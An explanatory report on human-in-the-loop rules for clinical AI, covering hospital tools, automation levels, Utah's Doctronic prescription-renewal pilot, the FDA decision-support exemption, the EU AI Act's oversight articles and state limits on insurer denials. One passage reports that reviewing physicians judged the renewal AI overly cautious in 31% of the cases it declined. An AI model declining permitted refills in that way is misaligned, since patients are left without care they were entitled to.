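# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Clinical AI, and Why Hospitals Resist Fixed Legal Definitions of It

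## What AI do hospitals use, and what is a human-in-the-loop?

Clinical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to assess, diagnose, treat or monitor patients, or to inform that work. Under a human-in-the-loop requirement, a person, usually a doctor or nurse, must review or approve the software's output before it takes effect. American hospitals have long relied on this review as their main safeguard against computer error, mostly by custom and internal policy. State legislators have begun to write it into law, which means defining the software it covers, and hospital associations often object to their definitions.

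The AI software hospitals use ranges from programs based on methods from the 1970s to ones that talk to patients and change their insulin dose. Much of it is clinical decision support (CDS), a term for programs that give clinicians alerts, scores, predictions or recommendations about a patient, whether or not they use AI.

### Seven tools as a clinician meets them

The most familiar example is the drug-interaction alert. When a doctor orders a medicine in the electronic health record, a box warns her if it clashes with something the patient already takes. She can then change the order or override the alert and go ahead. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023, 98% of which staff overrode. The staff were not necessarily careless, because many alerts are false alarms. But according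 to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms lead clinicians to dismiss alerts by habit, including the ones that matter.

An early warning score adds up points for abnormal vital signs. Acute hospitals in England must use one called NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, 2026). The scoring system fits on one printed chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017). A patient scores 7 out of a possible 20 if they breathe 22 times a minute (2 points), have an oxygen saturation of 94% on ordinary air (1), a systolic blood pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 115 (2) and a temperature of 38.5°C (1), and are fully alert (0). Under the Royal College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a score of 7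 calls for an urgent or emergency response by a team that includes staff with critical care skills. A nurse can add up the points by hand, or a computer can do it and send staff the result. In one American emergency department that Scott and colleagues reviewed, a score of 5 triggered a text to the charge nurse and the physician with the score and the bed number.

A machine-learned prediction looks much the same on the screen. The clinician sees a number or a coloured flag that marks a patient as likely to need intensive care or to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She then decides whether to go to the bedside, order tests or wait.

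Imaging triage software analyses each scan as it comes off the machine and moves a suspected emergency, such as a bleed in the brain, up the radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads the scan, but sooner. AI has spread furthest in medical imaging. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for imaging.

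An ambient scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Hospitals often buy it as a secretarial aid. Some scribes also draft bills, suggest diagnoses or propose treatments for the doctor to verify, so Angus and colleagues class them as hybrids of business and clinical software.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also summarise charts. At Stanford, clinicians can question a patient's whole record through a system called ChatEHR. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its summaries contained 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that contradict the record) each. The training video stresses that users must verify the output before basing a decision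 on it. A separate Stanford tool emailed draft discharge summaries every morning to 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit, who could use, edit or ignore them. The physicians assessed 100 drafts and found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). One draft recorded a patient's switch to antibiotic tablets but left out that the treatment course was already over and that the tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. The physician rated that omission as likely to cause moderate harm, though independent reviewers later saw no risk in it.

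The last type is the agent, software that takes actions as well as producing text. UpDoc, a start-up whose product Stanford, Cleveland Clinic and other health systems are deploying, makes one for diabetes. It calls or messages patients at home to collect their blood sugar readings, and adjusts their insulin. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, UpDoc's chief executive, the physician Sharif Vakili, describes first prescribing a treatment plan with fixed limits, within which the agent may change the dose without further approval.

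### Written rules and learned patterns

People wrote the rules behind the drug-interaction alert and NEWS2. For decades, much of AI was software like this, made of rules of the form "if X, then Y". Anyone with access to the rules can trace an output to the one that produced it. NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results, as *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* points out, because the experts who designed it used only vital signs.

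To build a learned tool, developers give a program past cases and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its predictions fit those outcomes as closely as possible. The developers of eCARTv5, a deterioration score, used 901,491 hospital admissions, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The program combines vital signs, laboratory values, demographics and nursing documentation to estimate how likely the patient is to die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. It set the weight of each item itself, and a nurse could not check the calculation by hand.

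Such a program can learn patterns that nobody would have written down as rules. The California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 2575* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in health care, describes a hospital that trained models on 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended sending people with asthma home. Those patients had died less often in the data, but only because doctors had always given them more intensive care. Developers can also train a program on the wrong data. JCOTS's *AI in Healthcare* (2025), a study for the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, reports that a sepsis model used at hundreds of American hospitals performed far worse on real patients than its developer had reported, partly because its training data came from billing codes.

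A simple score can predict deterioration as accurately as some AI tools. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at Yale New Haven Health. It measured how often each score ranked a patient who would deteriorate above one who would not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. eCARTv5 came first at 0.895. The original NEWS, a free pencil-and-paper score, reached 0.829, about the same as one commercial AI score, the Rothman Index (0.828), and higher than another, the Epic Deterioration Index (0.808), the most widely available of its kind. NEWS also raised fewer false alarms than either. The paper lists an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, which is a reason for some caution about eCARTv5's result but does not explain why NEWS did so well.

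| Tool | Source of its output |
|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alert | Written rules |
| NEWS2 | Written points table |
| Sepsis or deterioration prediction | Learned from past admissions |
| Imaging triage | Learned from past scans |
| Ambient scribe | Learned (speech and language models) |
| Chart summary | Learned (language model) |
| UpDoc's insulin agent | Written dosing rules, learned conversation |

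UpDoc, in the last row, is hard to put in a single category. Its dosing logic is a fixed algorithm, and a language model only conducts the conversation, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) lists the product under drug dose calculators. Definitions of AI also differ on whether to include fixed rules. Angus and colleagues confined their review to newer, learned systems, while the California bill covered tools built on either clinical guidelines or training data. Under the bill's wider definition, the old pop-up alert carries the same legal duties as the agent.

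### In the loop, on the loop, autonomous

How a tool works doesn't determine how closely people supervise it. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) classify hospital AI by the human's role. When AI is human-in-the-loop, a staff member reviews the output and decides whether and how to use it. Stanford's discharge summaries worked this way, since a draft had no effect until a physician chose to use it.

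In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the AI acts first, and staff watch, check a sample afterwards or step in when the system refers a case to them. UpDoc's agent works this way. It changes the dose within limits its physician has set, and physicians double-check the system. The main advantage is that the AI can handle a greater volume of work. Vakili says that in a trial of an earlier research version, patients in the AI group had five times as many prescription adjustments for the same labour, a gain that would shrink if a doctor had to approve each one. However, staff may learn of problems late. STAT's opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) likens the human on the loop to a school principal who hears of a problem only when a pupil turns up at the office.

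In a fully autonomous system, no one watches individual cases. The usual example is screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. A camera photographs the eye and the software returns a result without an eye specialist reading the image first. The term "autonomous AI" also covers on-the-loop systems, because their output takes effect without a clinician approving each case.

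These labels describe an arrangement around the software, and the arrangement can change while the software stays the same. In Utah, for example, a service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions outside hospitals since January 2026, charging $4 under a state programme that waives certain laws for promising technology. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the system works alone unless its own rules require a clinician. The same product would thus pass through all three arrangements. Progress has been slow so far, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received through September. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing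 board, who had not known of the programme before its launch, asked the state to halt it.

Hospitals are mostly still cautious about letting AI act without a clinician's approval. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where participants looked at AI for blood pressure treatment. They found that most products either display data or recommend a change that a clinician must approve. Many health systems were uneasy about giving AI more autonomy. But in MedCity News' *We're Close to Clinical AI with No Human in the Loop* (2026), informatics leaders at NYU Langone Health predict that within about five years algorithms will adjust blood pressure medication with no human oversight.

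### Who controls what

The developer chooses the training data and the model's design, and decides what to tell buyers about them. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that puts the tool into use. It decides which wards get the tool, what score triggers an alarm, who receives the alarm and how long staff have to respond. Hospitals often know little about the tools they buy. When California's attorney general surveyed hospitals in 2022, many said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was fair and lacked insight into how the vendor had built it. Stanford, which built ChatEHR itself, is both developer and deployer.

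Clinicians can accept, edit or override an output in individual cases, but they seldom decide whether to deploy the tool. Patients have the least control. UpDoc's patients consent to the agent and Doctronic's customers seek out the service, but a ward patient may never learn that a deterioration score exists.

Insurers decide what to pay for, and they don't pay for most AI tools. They also use their own AI to assess claims and requests for treatment. The FDA clears software that counts as a medical device, which excludes much decision-support software. States license doctors and nurses, and California's attorney general has advised that only humans can hold a licence to practise medicine there.

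### One phrase, several enforcers

Nearly everyone in this list says that AI should support clinicians, not replace them. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence". This position suits each group for a different reason. Hospitals can adopt new tools while a licensed professional still makes the decision, in line with legal expectations. Physicians keep their authority over diagnosis and treatment. Nurses see it as a limit on their employers, who might otherwise press them to defer to AI or use it to cut staff.

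Hospitals, doctors and nurses all support keeping a human in the loop, but they disagree about enforcing it. The American Hospital Association's *Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* (2025) favoured voluntary standards and flexibility for the tools hospitals use. For insurers, it called for a requirement that a qualified clinician independently review every recommendation to deny care. The California Nurses Association wanted firm rules for hospitals too. It co-sponsored AB 2575, which would give staff a legal right to override AI and bar employers from punishing them for doing so. The state's hospital association opposed the bill as overly broad, and so did the California Medical Association, which represents physicians.

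The dispute over human-in-the-loop requirements is partly factual, over whether human review works as a safeguard. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when a clinician changes nothing in an AI draft, the draft may have been right or the clinician may not have checked it carefully, and people tend to trust a machine's output too readily (automation bias). The rest of the dispute is about drafting, specifically whether a law can define the software it applies to when that software ranges from a score that could be worked out with pencil and paper to an agent that doses insulin.

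## When does AI support a clinician, and when does it replace one?

Hospitals, doctors and nurses agree that AI should support clinicians rather than replace them, but a single program can do both. Caring for a patient involves several kinds of work, and software may take over one entirely while leaving the rest to people. Support and replacement are therefore ends of a scale, and a tool's place on it depends on how much of the work it does and what the hospital connects it to.

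### Dividing up the work

The standard account of this scale comes from research on automation in fields such as aviation. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. When a patient has a fever, for example, a nurse takes observations and blood, a doctor concludes that an infection is likely and chooses an antibiotic, and the nurse gives it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

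The three researchers used a ten-point scale for the choice of action. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. The line between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop arrangements falls between levels 5 and 6.

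Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised designers to consider first whether automation would make the people using it less aware of the situation, complacent or less skilled, and then how reliable it was and how much harm a wrong action could do. Where a mistake could do serious harm, they were more willing to automate the analysis of information than the choice of what to do.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has its own classes, which it wrote for the code set that American doctors use to bill for their services. They sort software by what it contributes to a service:

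- **Assistive** software detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing a conclusion. A program that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram is assistive.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or quantifies data and produces something clinically meaningful, which a doctor must still interpret.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion by itself, with no doctor involved at the time.

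The AMA divides its autonomous class into three levels. At level I, the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and a doctor must act to carry them out. At level II, it starts the process but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At level III, it starts the process and a doctor must act to stop it. The AMA uses "autonomous" more broadly than its ordinary meaning, because a level I tool has no effect on the patient until a doctor acts. The AMA has produced a separate framework for AI agents.

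### One score, four arrangements

The same calculation can fall at very different points on the scale between supporting a clinician and replacing one. Suppose a hospital uses a deterioration score to monitor a man recovering from bowel surgery, and one night his score rises.

In the simplest arrangement, the score is a number on the patient's chart. The software gathers and analyses the data but suggests nothing. The clinician decides whether the score fits the patient, what might be causing it, and what to do. She also decides whether to look at it, so a high score can go unread until morning.

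Next, the hospital turns the score into an alert. When the score passes a threshold, the doctor on call must examine the patient within half an hour. She still makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, but she no longer decides which patient to see first. The people who set the threshold made that decision months earlier, without knowing who else would be ill that night.

In the third arrangement, which is point 5 on the ten-point scale, the alert arrives with a pre-filled order for suspected sepsis (blood cultures, fluids and an antibiotic) that needs only her signature. She can still examine the man, change the order or refuse it, but in practice she is now asking "is there a reason not to sign?" instead of "what is wrong with this patient?" The score may have risen because he is bleeding internally, and to notice that, she has to do the diagnostic work that the order makes appear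 finished.

Finally, the hospital lets a high score trigger a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who attend emergencies on the wards, without approval from anyone on the ward. The ward staff no longer make the decision to escalate, but the team still examines the man and decides how to treat him.

The automatic call is the most automated of the four, but it may leave clinicians more judgment about treatment than the pre-filled order does. An unnecessary call wastes the team's time rather than exposing a patient to an antibiotic they don't need. A rule that required only a clinician's approval of the output would permit the pre-filled order but not the automatic call.

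The pre-filled order also shows how a doctor can sign without exercising judgment. Signing takes one click, while disagreeing takes an examination, a new order and perhaps a written reason. A doctor with a long queue may see only the information the software displays, and the chart will record the same signature whether she thought for ten minutes or not at all.

Cursory review by clinicians predates AI. Covering clinicians often approve renewals of long-term medicines from a queue, with little review of recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office concedes that precise national figures on how closely clinicians review these requests are scarce.

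### The licensing rule

State licensing law sets a firmer limit. In California, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, so AI may not diagnose or treat a patient, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis*. In a January 2025 legal advisory on AI in healthcare, the state's attorney general likewise warned that California law does not let anyone delegate the practice of medicine to AI. The attorney general added that using AI to make treatment decisions, or to override a clinician's, may violate the state's ban on corporations practising medicine.

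The rule specifies who must decide, but is much less specific about how. Doctors in California may use AI as a tool. They need not see a patient in person, or even speak to them in real time, if the standard of care allows it. That standard is the skill and care that a reasonably careful doctor would use in the same situation. To prescribe, a doctor needs an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason. A doctor who signs the sepsis order without reading it may fall short of the standard of care, but she is licensed and, at least formally, made the decision. The automatic call is also hard to describe as practising medicine, because many hospitals let a worried relative call the same team.

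The licensing rule mainly blocks software that diagnoses or prescribes without a clinician's name attached. The July version of AB 1979, a 2026 California bill, made this limit explicit by barring hospitals and clinics from using AI to independently perform functions that require a licence.

### A machine that reads the eye

Regulators allow some software to work autonomously. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months. It was the first device the agency had authorised to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image.

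Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy on 900 patients at ten primary care sites in their *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). Staff with no experience of eye photography took the pictures, and specialists at a reading centre made the reference diagnoses from more detailed images. The software correctly cleared about 90% of the patients without more than mild disease and detected about 87% of those with it, missing roughly one in eight. When the software is used autonomously, no clinician reviews the images to catch such misses. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device.

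That error rate has to be compared with the alternative, which is often no examination. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 diabetic patients aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes appointment completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist went. This is good evidence that autonomous AI can get more people screened, although the trial was small and did not measure whether screening saved anyone's sight.

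The eye test is an easy case because the question is narrow, there are only two answers, and specialists can check them against a reference standard. Licensed people are also involved before and after the software is used, since a clinician orders the examination and an eye specialist sees anyone with a positive result.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's service in Utah goes further, since its output is a prescription. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy grant such waivers temporarily to companies that want to test AI.

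Doctronic's proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and applies clinical guidelines. If the answers fit the guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days; if they don't, it passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The software performs all four of Parasuraman's functions, from gathering information to acting.

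Doctors review every renewal beforehand in the first phase, every renewal afterward in the second, and a monthly sample of 5% to 10% in the third. In the third phase, at least 90% of renewals would therefore go without a doctor's review unless the system referred them to a doctor or the patient or a pharmacist asked for one.

The agreement also contains an unusually explicit example of a clinician signing without exercising judgment. The state promised not to discipline a clinician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no contact with the patient. The waiver does not apply in court, so patients who are harmed can still sue Doctronic.

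On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They argued that each renewal requires a new clinical assessment, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a fair answer about phase one, but the board's objection is strongest for phase three, when physicians will no longer review most decisions. Officials said the system would have to prove safe in each phase before moving to the next, and that doctors would still check a random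 sample of its output in phase three.

The office made a better defence in its May memorandum, which compared the pilot with the way doctors actually renew prescriptions. Most states let pharmacists issue some emergency or continuation refills from dispensing history alone, and telehealth doctors renew medicines for people whose records they have never seen. The office argued that making Doctronic obtain a patient's full health record would hold it to a standard that several of these channels don't meet. But it conceded that a full record is most informative for long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, but not require them, to share their records.

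The memorandum also proposed tighter limits. Doctronic would stop renewing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and would ask patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill. The office wanted the company to delete a clause in its terms of service disclaiming liability for malpractice. It reasoned that Doctronic was functionally exercising clinical judgment, even though doctors were still approving every prescription at the time.

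The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. Physicians thought the AI was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

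These physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so they might not know if it had failed to ask about something important. The state has since begun an independent review. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit either, since most measurements of benefit belong to the later phases.

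Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, was praising the company's product when he told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop "but the AI is still doing all the work". His remark also describes how a human-in-the-loop arrangement can involve little human judgment.

*States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the pilot was still in phase one in early November 2026, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. The original agreement ran for 12 months from October 2025 and allowed one extension. State officials and the licensing board now have a joint working group. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

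In October, Utah widened the experiment by approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Nolla Health, a company approved that month, will go beyond renewals and write first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) puts the starting price at $4.99 a month. Hospitals are also taking part, with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organisations that signed contracts to test tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

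On 24 November the state's AI office published draft legislation that would make these temporary arrangements permanent. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of AI system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision". A directive system follows a pre-approved written protocol and acts before any provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the individual patient before it reaches the patient.

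Utah and the AMA both use the labels "assistive" and "autonomous," but they can classify the same tool differently. The pre-filled sepsis order would be assistive in Utah, because nothing happens until the doctor signs. Under the AMA's scheme it arguably counts as autonomous at level I, because the software reached the conclusion and the doctor only has to carry it out.

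## What human review do regulators and laws require?

State licensing law reserves medical decisions for licensed people but sets few rules for how they make them. Newer rules are more specific. The FDA exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can check the basis of its advice. The European Union will require hospitals to appoint trained overseers who can override or stop a system. A growing number of American states want a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care, and a few regulate AI in treatment. Any of these might count as a human-in-the-loop requirement, but some require only that a human be present, while others require one who can understand the output, who makes the decision, or who is free to reject the machine's recommendation.

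### The FDA's exemption for advice a clinician can check

Congress created the American exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It takes some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, so a developer can sell it without going through the FDA. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in non-binding guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet all four of these criteria:

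1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional, not a patient.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not "rely primarily" on them.

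The first two criteria concern data. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, but hourly readings of pulse and oxygen form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device. The third criterion excludes software that advises patients directly, such as a calculator that tells a diabetic how much insulin to take.

The fourth criterion concerns human review. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's transcript of the agency's text, lists what the FDA recommends that developers disclose. Clinicians should know the software's purpose, which patients it suits, what data it needs, and how the developer built and tested it. They should also see information specific to their patient, including any missing or unexpected data, so that they can judge whether the software's recommendation fits the patient.

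In one FDA example, software reads a woman's medical record and her latest mammogram report, then suggests follow-up options. The decision is not urgent, so the doctor has plenty of time to review the basis for the advice, but the FDA regards the software as a device because the doctor lacks the information to do so. The label identifies the intended users, and the developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics. However, the developer does not adequately disclose which items in the record the software considers, how the training and test data differ, or which variables drove the recommendation.

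Clinicians also need time to read the information. The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because automation bias gets worse when a clinician has to act quickly. A program that detects sepsis or a stroke and sounds an alarm is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

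A sepsis alert has a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, since nothing happens to the patient until a doctor responds. But the FDA considers the doctor's review too hurried to replace its own, which is awkward for hospitals that offer clinician review as their main safeguard.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA replaced the 2022 version of the guidance on 6 January 2026. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, but one of them affects how much work the human does. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could only offer a list of options under the old guidance. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may suggest one antibiotic based on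 a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

The change makes sense when only one treatment is appropriate, since adding worse ones to the list helps nobody. But the developer decides whether that is the case, and a doctor shown a single suggestion only has to agree with it instead of choosing from a list. The change is also a promise about enforcement rather than a new exemption, so the FDA could later withdraw it without a change in the law.

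The revision also changed how the FDA treats urgency. Time-critical software used to fail the third criterion automatically. The FDA now considers urgency mostly under the fourth, along with how automated the software is, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. Some of the old language remained, which the analysis suggested was an oversight. On 29 January, the FDA reissued the guidance to delete a stray reference to time-critical decisions. The guidance still lists a sepsis alarm as failing the third or fourth criterion, so little has changed for developers of such alarms.

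The exemption has limited value as a rule about human review, for two reasons. It concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can satisfy it even if no doctor ever opens the explanation. Software that does not qualify must go through device regulation, but it does not need a human reviewer, and the FDA has authorised devices, such as the diabetic eye test, that work without one. Because developers can avoid device regulation by making their software reviewable, they have a reason to describe their products as advice.

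The FDA may say more about generative AI. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that the agency released a discussion paper in August on regulating these tools according to their risk. The approach would account for a tool's autonomy and potential for error, with particular attention to tools that take clinical action.

### The European Union's competent overseer

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in every industry, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, a category that covers most software used to inform diagnosis or treatment. Article 14 specifies what developers' systems must allow a human to do, and Article 26 specifies whom deployers, such as hospitals, must assign to oversee them.

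Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The developer must build some of these abilities into the product and identify others for the hospital to put in place. The Act requires each ability only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate" in the circumstances. The duty on automation bias is especially modest, because the developer must help the overseer remain aware of the bias but need not ensure that she resists it.

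Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The authority requirement is useful because a night nurse may understand a deterioration score but be unable to depart from it without a doctor's permission. The hospital must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

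Neither article requires a clinician to approve each output. An insulin agent that changes doses by itself could comply if a trained person monitored it and could reverse its decisions or switch it off. The Act therefore permits human-on-the-loop arrangements that a rule requiring prior approval would forbid. In other respects it is stricter than the FDA's exemption, which does not require a stop button and places no duties on hospitals.

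Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for AI medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The rules for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Legislators delayed the rules because standards and national authorities were not ready, and because they feared that companies would face high costs without knowing how to comply.

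Many products will be exempt for longer, because a system already on the market on the relevant date does not have to comply until its developer significantly changes its design. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that model went on sale, so a company that sells one copy of a scan-reading program in July 2028 can go on selling identical copies afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, so it could matter a great deal whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

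The European Commission could also narrow the human oversight rules before they take effect. The amendments let it limit any of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection, and it must specify these cases by August 2027. It could therefore limit Article 14, which requires makers to design for human oversight, but not Article 26, which requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers. Hospitals could conceivably have to appoint overseers for devices whose makers have been partly excused from designing for oversight, though the Commission is not allowed to reduce the overall level of protection.

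Device makers wanted more and lobbied for a single route to compliance through medical device law. The trade body MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had secured an exemption while medical devices had not. Device makers may still get that single route, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

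The Act's staff training duty, which already applies, became weaker in July. It originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Now organisations need only take measures to support staff in learning, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a specific level. Until 2028, the Act requires a European hospital to offer training on its AI devices but not to put a competent person in charge of them.

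### Who may deny a claim

American law sets its strictest requirements for human review on decisions by insurers. Many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval before giving it. Legislators worry that AI will lead insurers to refuse necessary care in bulk.

California set the pattern in 2024 with SB 1120, under which only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Software may only assist with that decision. *Beyond the buzz, state lawmakers weigh in on health care AI* (Robeznieks, 2025) lists SB 1120 among the first wave of state laws on AI in health care in 2024.

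A similar federal rule applies to Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover many older Americans. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the case. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told plans in 2024 that they could use algorithms to help but had to base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. For example, a plan cannot stop paying for a patient's nursing home stay based only on a prediction of how long similar patients stay.

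Washington's law, which took effect in June 2026, is more specific about the reviewer's duties. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires the clinician who denies a request to consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. An algorithm may approve requests by itself, but it may not deny care for lack of medical necessity without human review. Both chambers passed the bill with no votes against.

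The detail matters because many of these laws use the word "sole". Iowa, for instance, bars AI from being the sole basis for denying a request on grounds of medical necessity. On its own, that wording might let a reviewer glance at the AI's recommendation and click "deny", because a person would then have been involved too. Iowa guards against this by requiring a qualified reviewer to make the denial, and Washington by listing what the reviewer must consider.

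Utah's wording is broader. From January 2027, whoever refuses a request on clinical grounds must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on "recommendations from any other source", according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). This rule doesn't depend on a definition of AI, because it applies equally to recommendations from a machine-learned model, a printed guideline or a colleague. Only a separate duty to disclose whether the insurer uses AI to review requests, summarised in the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), requires deciding what counts as AI.

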